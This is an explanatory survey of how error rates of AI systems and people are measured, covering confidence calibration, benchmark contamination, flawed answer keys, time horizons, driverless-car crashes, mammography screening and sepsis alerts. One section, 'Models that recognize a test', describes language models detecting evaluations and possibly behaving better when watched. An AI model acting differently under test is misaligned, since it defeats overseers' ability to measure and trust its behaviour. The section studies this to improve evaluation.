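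Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence as a percentage. Average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy was 79 percent. On one test, which asked for a person's likely age at death, models marketed for reasoning were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15. This need not conflict with the finding that reasoning damages calibration, because the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. A model may give the same wrong answer in nine runs out of ten and still state 60 percent confidence when asked. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence therefore needs to know which kind was tested.

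Stated confidence can be much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model gave itself an average chance of 62 percent on the other 87, but settled 9 of them, or 10 percent. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a 50 percent chance.

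The estimates still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the estimates to choose where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would settle. The design also exaggerates the overconfidence, because choosing problems for their high estimates tends to favor overestimates. No mathematicians estimated their own chances on the same list, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have done better.

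Some of the improvement from calibration training carries over to new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates before and after reasoning, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. It reports results separately for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that it treats as a more extreme shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted confidence using questions in one language and tested it in others. The expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own word probabilities. The method's mathematical guarantee no longer applies once the questions change.

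### Weather forecasters and physicians

People's calibration varies just as widely. American weather forecasters have given percentage chances of rain since the 1960s. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported on nearly 25,000 such forecasts made in Chicago over four years. When forecasters said 30 percent, it rained close to 30 percent of the time, and the match was about as good for other percentages.

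Doctors did far worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981), by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. The doctors examined about 1,500 patients with a cough and estimated each one's chance of pneumonia before seeing an X-ray. When they put the chance at close to 90 percent, at most about one in five of those patients had it.

The usual explanation is feedback. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a doctor may never hear what became of a patient. That is probably much of the reason, but the two jobs differ in other ways. Few of the coughing patients had pneumonia, whereas rain is common in Chicago. A doctor who fears missing a dangerous illness may also give a high probability to justify an X-ray, which a forecaster has less reason to do. Neither study followed its participants to a new setting, so the forecasters'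 record in Chicago doesn't prove that they would have been calibrated in a different climate.

### Why harder questions bring more overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favor a simple explanation that doesn't require people to be vain. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but people have only a rough sense of how difficult a question is, so their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. Suppose that on a medium test, people are right 75 percent of the time and are 75 percent confident, and that their confidence moves half as far as their accuracy. If accuracy falls to 55 percent on a hard test, confidence falls only to 65 percent. If accuracy rises to 95 percent on an easy test, confidence rises only to 85 percent.

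Language models show the same pattern. In the age-at-death test, the researchers used official life tables to set the difficulty exactly. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34 percent and their chance of being right was about 10 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence rose to 80 percent and their chance of being right rose to 92 percent. The pattern was much weaker in the reasoning models.

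When cases get harder, an evaluator should expect both people and programs to be overconfident. The direction of the error is fairly predictable, but its size isn't.

### People and machines on the same questions

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the quiz competition in *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 243 questions, each a series of clues that gradually get easier, and held live matches between 17 human teams and three language models, including GPT-4. A team could interrupt as soon as it felt sure enough to answer. People were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. The models, especially GPT-4, were overconfident on the early, less informative clues.

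This was a shift for the models but hardly for the players, because the question writers could see an older model's guesses as they worked and rewrote clues until it failed. The researchers had also used ordinary quiz questions to set each model's threshold for interrupting, so some of the early wrong answers were the same kind of failure as the hospital's 90 percent rule. The players were experienced at judging when to answer, and newer models might do better.

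ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 newer models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable without local knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with 25 percent confidence. The human score was 0.105, but it came from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, so it gives little idea of how people in general would do.

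Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, added varying amounts of noise to 4,800 images, had people and neural networks classify them, and collected confidence from both. People rated theirs as low, medium or high. These ratings are useful for combining people's answers with a network's, but they can't be compared with a percentage. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, found that people's uncertainty about such noisy images correlated with the networks' at 0.35 at most. People and networks are often unsure about different images, so either may catch mistakes that the other makes with high confidence.

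None of these studies measured the calibration of both people and programs before and after the same shift. Shankar and colleagues tested both on the same new photographs but compared their error rates, and forecasting tournaments score both on the same future events without isolating a change of conditions. People had a slight edge on the quiz questions designed to fool machines, but experts can do badly even in their own clinics, as in the pneumonia study. These results don't establish whose confidence is more reliable after a shift.

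A program's miscalibration is easier to discover and correct than a doctor's. If a program's accuracy on its 90-percent-confidence answers has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, labeling 100 of those answers would reveal the drop, with a margin of error of about 9 points. An engineer could then refit *T*. A doctor who wrote down percentages could be checked the same way, but might take years to make 100 estimates near 90 percent. Until a hospital has such labels, it can reasonably use a program's confidence to decide which films a radiologist should check first, but not to predict how many errors will remain among the rest.

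## When test scores do not describe performance in use

So far, we have assumed that the test cases were new to the judge. That assumption often fails for language models, because they learn from huge collections of web text, and many of their tests are also on the web. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory, which won't help with a user's new questions.

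Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the questions it hasn't seen. If 20 percent of a test leaked into its training data and it answers all of those questions correctly, it scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68 percent. Increasing the test from 1,000 to 100,000 questions reduces the margin of error from about 2.9 points to about 0.3, but the score still overstates the model's performance on unseen questions by 8 points.

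If a share *f* of the test leaked and the model answers all of it correctly, the measured error rate is (1 − *f*) times the true one. A leak of one fifth of the test would lower a 40 percent error rate to 32 percent. It would lower a 2 percent error rate to 1.6 percent, which changes the score by less than half a point but still hides a fifth of the errors. Leaks can also reverse a ranking. The model with the 40 percent true error rate would score 68 percent on the leaked test, beating a rival that has seen none of the test and solves 65 percent of new questions.

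Leaked questions are a kind of hidden subgroup on which the model does unusually well, and they almost disappear in use. An evaluator who knew *f*, the share of test questions that leaked, could correct the score. For example, if *f* is 0.2 and the model gets every leaked question right, a score of 68% means it got (68 − 20)/0.8 = 60% of the other questions right. But people outside the company that trained the model rarely know *f*, and a model may not remember every leaked answer.

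### Writing a second test

One way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and keep it private. GSM8k, which OpenAI published in 2021, has about 8,500 grade-school math problems, and by 2024 the top models were scoring over 95 percent on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) introduced a matching test called GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other people solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems on which the two answers differed. The team then made more checks and matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

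A lower score on the new test would mean little if its problems were harder, so the team compared the difficulty of the two tests. People shown five problems, one of them from GSM1k, picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both.

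The most affected models did 8 percent worse on the new problems than on GSM8k, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse to some degree. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that they had memorized part of it.

The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, had little or no gap between their scores on the old and new questions. They may have had cleaner training data, but Zhang and colleagues lean toward the view that a strong model can solve new questions just as well as old ones it may have seen. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company probably hadn't cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the weaker models had not simply memorized the answers. Phi-2's score fell 6 percent on the new problems, but it still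 solved over half of them.

Private tests may not stay private. To score commercial models, the team had to send GSM1k to the companies' servers and trust the companies not to train on it.

### Comparing dates and altering questions

Questions written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its training data. If a model gets 90 percent of older questions right and 70 percent of newer ones, contamination is a likely cause, although the newer questions may also be harder. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Japanese medical licensing exams from 2019 and 2025. Its headline accuracies of 95.6 to 97.2 percent combine the two years, so they don't show whether the models did worse on the newer exam. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 theoretical physics problems, will make such comparisons easier by adding dated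 problems from newly published research.

Altering an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions.

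All six models did worse on the altered versions of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers. Llama's error rate tripled, from 19 to 57 percent, although the patients in the questions hadn't changed.

Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That may be part of it, but the altered questions are also harder. To choose "none of the other answers", the model has to rule out every other option, when before it only had to recognize the right one. Physicians might score lower too, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models' drop was unusual.

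*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* does compare models with physicians. Its questions exploit the habit of giving a familiar answer when the case calls for a different one. Models including OpenAI's o1 did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident. But the questions target a weakness of language models, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare on ordinary patients. Both studies also used models that are now old. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) offers a medical benchmark that evaluators can regenerate, so that models don't face the same questions each time.

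### Why OpenAI abandoned two coding tests

Developers can search their training data for text from a benchmark. They commonly remove passages that share long runs of words with it, but this misses paraphrases. Customers can't search the training data, but they can prompt the model to see what benchmark text it reproduces.

OpenAI checked whether tasks had leaked into models' training data from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects that developers had used since 2024 to track progress. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and software runs hidden tests on the model's repair. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model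 could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's identification number. This shows that leaks occurred, but OpenAI didn't publish a count of leaked tasks, so nobody can use the result to correct a score.

OpenAI also found flaws in the hidden tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 percent of the benchmark. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it left out. A model working only from the descriptions might therefore not score much above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

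GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Leaks raise the scores of models that have memorized the answers. This partly offsets the effect of flawed tests, which lower the scores of models that do good work, but nobody knows by how much.

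OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Over eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation after a second audit. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 27.4 percent of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken.

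If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which is possible because some of them have tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Its error rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 0 percent, if it passed all of them, to 28 percent, if it passed all the broken ones. With 731 tasks, the sampling error in the published score is only about 3 points either way.

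### Unpublished problems and wrong answer keys

Leaks can't explain everything that models do well. AI agents have now solved several famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and these had no known answers to leak. But we can't calculate an error rate from these successes without also counting the failures.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. An expert in the right specialty could solve most of the problems in about a day or less, and each had a definite answer that was hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, got 49 right. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest system got 21. With only 50 problems and one run of each, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's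 error rate runs from under 1 percent to about 10 percent.

Without web search, Astra still solved 46. Chandra and colleagues conclude that models have memorized much of the physics literature. This memory differs from contamination because it also helps with new problems, as a physicist's knowledge of the literature does. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because many contributors made their problems by changing details of a calculation they had already published. Some also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out leaks.

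The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were correct.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 percent of questions and the model never makes the same mistake as the key. A model with a true error rate of 10 percent will appear to be wrong 14.5 percent of the time. If the true error rate is 1 percent, the model will appear to be wrong about 6 percent of the time, and most of those apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. The same would happen to a person who knew more than the people who wrote the test.

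Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found errors in the questions or grading of six popular physics benchmarks. In the three that draw on existing exercises, physicists reviewed 152 cases scored as failures and attributed only four to mistakes by the model. One grading program had given zero for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6*P*/18, an equivalent expression. On a test of condensed matter physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent after the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one, so its published error rate had been about three times the corrected rate.

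On four of the six benchmarks, though, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Such a review can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it would miss any errors in the answers that were marked correct. A wrong answer is less likely to be marked correct when the answer is a number that nobody could guess, because a model and an expert who reach the same number separately are probably both right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the expert had help from another AI, which could have made the same mistake.

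### When tests become too easy

A model that passes almost every task needs a harder test, and harder tests are expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, presents evidence from tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

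One reason is that evaluators can locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if they have enough tasks that it fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March, when METR was running short of sufficiently hard tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The better model's score was less certain, even though METR could run the model as often as it liked.

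METR's measurements also depend on how well it has timed people. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, models' time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress would hardly change, because the error would affect old and new models alike. Timing more people would help, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

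Many useful tasks also have no answer that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator can count errors on such tasks only by asking human judges, who are slow and may disagree.

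Scores on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete 80 percent of the time, with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. The benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to infer the benchmark figures from another index and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, a gap this large is a reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office.

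### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognize that it is being tested, and sometimes to behave differently as a result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, on being tested, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of a behavioral test.

Researchers can look in a model's internal calculations, as well as its words, for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They give the model prompts from both settings, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the numbers inside the network. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes did this in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5) at each network's best layer. This modest result shows that the information is present, but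 a probe may be responding to differences in style that never affect the model's answer.

Larger and newer models seem to be better at recognizing tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew predictably with model size. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of how models behave with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell which kind they were taking, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

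When a model behaves differently in cases it recognizes as tests, the effect on its score depends on how large the difference is. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of ordinary cases but in only 1 percent of the cases it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 percent. As with leaked questions, adding more test cases narrows the margin of error around 1.8 percent but does not bring the estimate closer to 5 percent. If the next model recognizes 95 percent of the test cases, the measured rate falls to 1.2 percent, and the model appears to be an improvement even though it breaks the rule just as often in ordinary use.

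These figures are invented, and the studies above measure recognition much better than they measure any change in behavior. The problem is probably most serious for tests of honesty or obedience, where the model could easily behave differently outside the test. It matters less for a physics calculation, which a model can't get right just by noticing that it is being tested. The problem doesn't arise for a chest X-ray classifier whose only input is the film, since it processes a test film the same way as a patient's.

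People who know about a test may change their behavior too, as when radiologists perform differently in a laboratory and in the clinic. An evaluator can't assume that either people or models perform better on a test than in use. People change their behavior because of what is at stake, whereas a model's behavior depends on what its training has linked with text that looks like a test. That training may have included descriptions of the test itself.

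The effect is easier to check for in a model than in a person. An evaluator can run the same case with and without the signs of a test, as often as necessary, or use stored requests from real users, though someone then has to label them. By contrast, Evans and colleagues needed nine months to hide 100 mammograms in radiologists' ordinary work. But a hospital could show the same mammograms to new radiologists for years, whereas a published benchmark may end up in the training data of every later model.

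## Cases where people and machines were both measured in use

Counting errors in real work avoids leaked questions and artificial test conditions. Researchers have done this, or come close, for both people and machines in driving, medicine and forecasting. The results depend on what they counted as an error, where the ground truth came from, and what changed after the test.

### Driving

Waymo runs taxis in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles of this driving. It compares Waymo's crashes per mile with human rates based on police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which also summarizes an earlier comparison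 over 7.1 million miles. In that comparison, Waymo's rate was 80 percent lower than the human rate for crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent lower for crashes reported to the police.

Companies must report their automated cars' crashes to the federal government, including minor scrapes, but human drivers often don't report theirs. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites a federal estimate that 60 percent of accidents with only property damage are not reported to the police.

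Researchers therefore raise the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Suppose police record 4 property-damage crashes per million miles but hear about only 40 percent of all such crashes. The true rate is then 4/0.4, or 10 per million miles. If a driverless taxi fleet reports every crash and has 6 per million miles, its rate would be 50 percent higher than the human rate before the correction and 40 percent lower after it.

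The correction for unreported crashes matters less for crashes with injuries, because people are more likely to report them. If a third of human injury crashes went unreported, the correction would multiply the human rate by 1.5. Without it, an 80 percent reduction would shrink to 70 percent. Mistakes in the correction are therefore unlikely to erase Waymo's advantage in injury crashes, but they could undermine a claim about minor scrapes.

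IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes the opposite approach. Researchers at the institute, which American insurers fund, removed minor crashes from the machines' figures and left the human figures unchanged. They judged that only 22 percent of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to tell the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these serious crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

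At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly discarded more than twice as many driverless Waymo crashes as they kept. Chance matters more, because a count of 64 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 82, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 75 percent. The human figure covers 222 billion miles and has almost no sampling error, but any errors in police records and mileage estimates affect it.

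Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Claims measure a different kind of error than crashes do, because a claim requires someone to hold the driver responsible.

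*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Suppose that over the same distance, humans have 100 crashes, 25 of them at intersections, and a machine has 40, 5 of them at intersections. An outsider can calculate from the crash reports alone that intersections account for 25 percent of the human crashes and 12.5 percent of the machine's. The paper's mix of crashes fits Waymo's finding about intersections, but it can't show how often any of these cars crash.

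The choice of human benchmark can matter more than any correction. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared several groups of drivers in San Francisco:

| | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Human Uber drivers | 15.5 |
| Human ride-hail drivers, two other estimates | 36.2 and 50.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, under two permits | 58.6 and 63.9 |

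The human estimates differ by a factor of more than three. Waymo's rival Cruise crashed about four times as often as the Uber drivers but only slightly more often than the highest human estimate. Waymo's figure comes from 14 crashes in under a million miles, so its true rate could plausibly have been 8 to 24 crashes per million miles. At that stage, nobody could have said with confidence whether Waymo was safer than an Uber driver.

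Waymo has since moved into new cities. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, including 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. At the human rate implied by the insurers' study, 8.6 million miles would produce about 34 crashes serious enough for a police report, which is enough to detect a large difference. That distance is far too short to compare deaths, because Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, or about 0.1 deaths per 8.6 million. The fatal crash rate is still better known for human drivers than for Waymo.

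A good record in one city also doesn't establish the rate in another. In the insurers' study the reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 68 percent overall, so it must have been smaller elsewhere. Actuaries handle this with credibility weighting, which gives a city's own record a weight of *m*/(*m* + *k*), where *m* is the distance driven there and *k* depends on how much cities differ. If *k* were 20 million miles, Atlanta's own record would count for 30 percent of its estimate, and the other cities' records would count for the rest.

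Crash rates leave out errors that don't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, which is illegal because children may be crossing. A car can do this many times without hitting anyone, and Austin's school district found out from cameras on its buses. The recall also changed the software, so data from miles driven before it come from an older version.

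### Breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared radiologists working with and without software in the same service at the same time. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening program to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, the program that Ambinder and colleagues examined. Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the rest.

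*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in ordinary reading, and 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false positive. Finding more cancers doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, since some small tumors grow too slowly to ever cause harm.

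Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after an all-clear, are the better check. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports 12 percent fewer of them in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

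Even a trial this large leaves much uncertainty about misses. With about 50,000 women in each group and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 under ordinary reading, there would be about 90 interval cancers in the ordinary-reading group and about 79 in the other. The confidence interval for the difference would run from 35 percent fewer in the second group to 19 percent more.

The rise in sensitivity is also less reassuring than it looks, because well over half of it could come from finding extra cancers at screening, without any fall in the number that surfaced later. Over the main part of the trial, ordinary reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and AI-supported reading found 6.4. With 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000, ordinary reading had a sensitivity of 5.0/6.8, or 74 percent. With the same rate of interval cancers, AI-supported reading would have had a sensitivity of 6.4/8.2, or 78 percent.

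Not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in 37 and none in the other 82. Because all the women had gone on to develop cancer, even the 37 may include some cases that no ordinary reader would have caught. Counting all interval cancers as misses therefore overstates the error rate, but in a randomized trial it should do so about equally in both groups.

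MASAI measured radiologists working without AI and radiologists working with it equally well, using ordinary patients and no planted cases. It didn't measure the software, Transpara, by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination. A hospital that let Transpara clear women without a radiologist couldn't use the trial to predict how many cancers the software would miss.

MASAI used version 1.7 of the software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for version 1.7. The update improved detection of cancers that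 radiologists already find, but not of those they miss. A screening service that buys version 2.1 will probably do at least as well as MASAI did, but the trial didn't test that version.

### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic, a patient-records software company, to alert staff to patients who may be developing it.

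The first version became a well-known example of a model that performed worse than its published figure. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Contagion, a magazine on infectious disease, reports that the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 reported by the company. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, or 7 percent of the sepsis cases.

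Part of the gap arose because Epic had used billing codes to determine who had sepsis, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

The results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. It adds that such figures are hard to compare partly because the model recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay, so an evaluator can score every prediction or only the highest one for each patient.

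The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by prediction or by patient. Suppose each patient without sepsis gets 100 predictions, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Specificity counted by prediction is then 99 percent. If the predictions were independent, only 37 percent of these patients (0.99 to the power of 100) would have no false alarms during their stay, and that would be the specificity counted by patient. Successive predictions for one patient are closely related, which makes the gap smaller, but nurses who answer the alarms will care about both figures.

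Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used one fixed formula at every hospital, while the second is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also means that two hospitals using version 2 have different models, so a test at one is weaker evidence about the other.

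*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than the Michigan result, but performance varied considerably between institutions and there were many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

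None of these figures gives the clinicians' own error rate. The 183 late-treated patients are only those the model flagged, and doctors don't record a risk score for every patient every few minutes. Hospitals could still learn a lot about clinicians' errors from when staff ordered tests and antibiotics. Measuring the errors of either the model or the clinicians gets harder once the alarms are in use, because a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents sepsis, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records.

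### Diagnosis by language models

Comparisons of language models with doctors in diagnosis still mostly use written cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that questions a patient and orders tests one step at a time. The system simulates a panel of experts and updates its hypotheses as results arrive (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The test cases are also simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. The doctor or program starts with a short summary and must ask for each further finding, which a language model supplies from the case file.

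Microsoft's AI diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A final diagnosis counted as an error if it didn't match the published one. Physicians got 36 percent right with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

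The lead is large, but neither side's error rate was measured in use. The journal chooses its cases because they are puzzling, and each doctor worked alone, whereas a hospital would call in specialists. The cases were also published, so some could have been in the models' training data. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

The ALLIANCE trial tested how doctors perform when they use such software themselves. In the trial, 82 physicians from seven hospitals received written cases of suspected rheumatic disease. One group could consult Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, while the other used ordinary search tools. Reviewers judged the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in, according to the trial's registration on Veeva.

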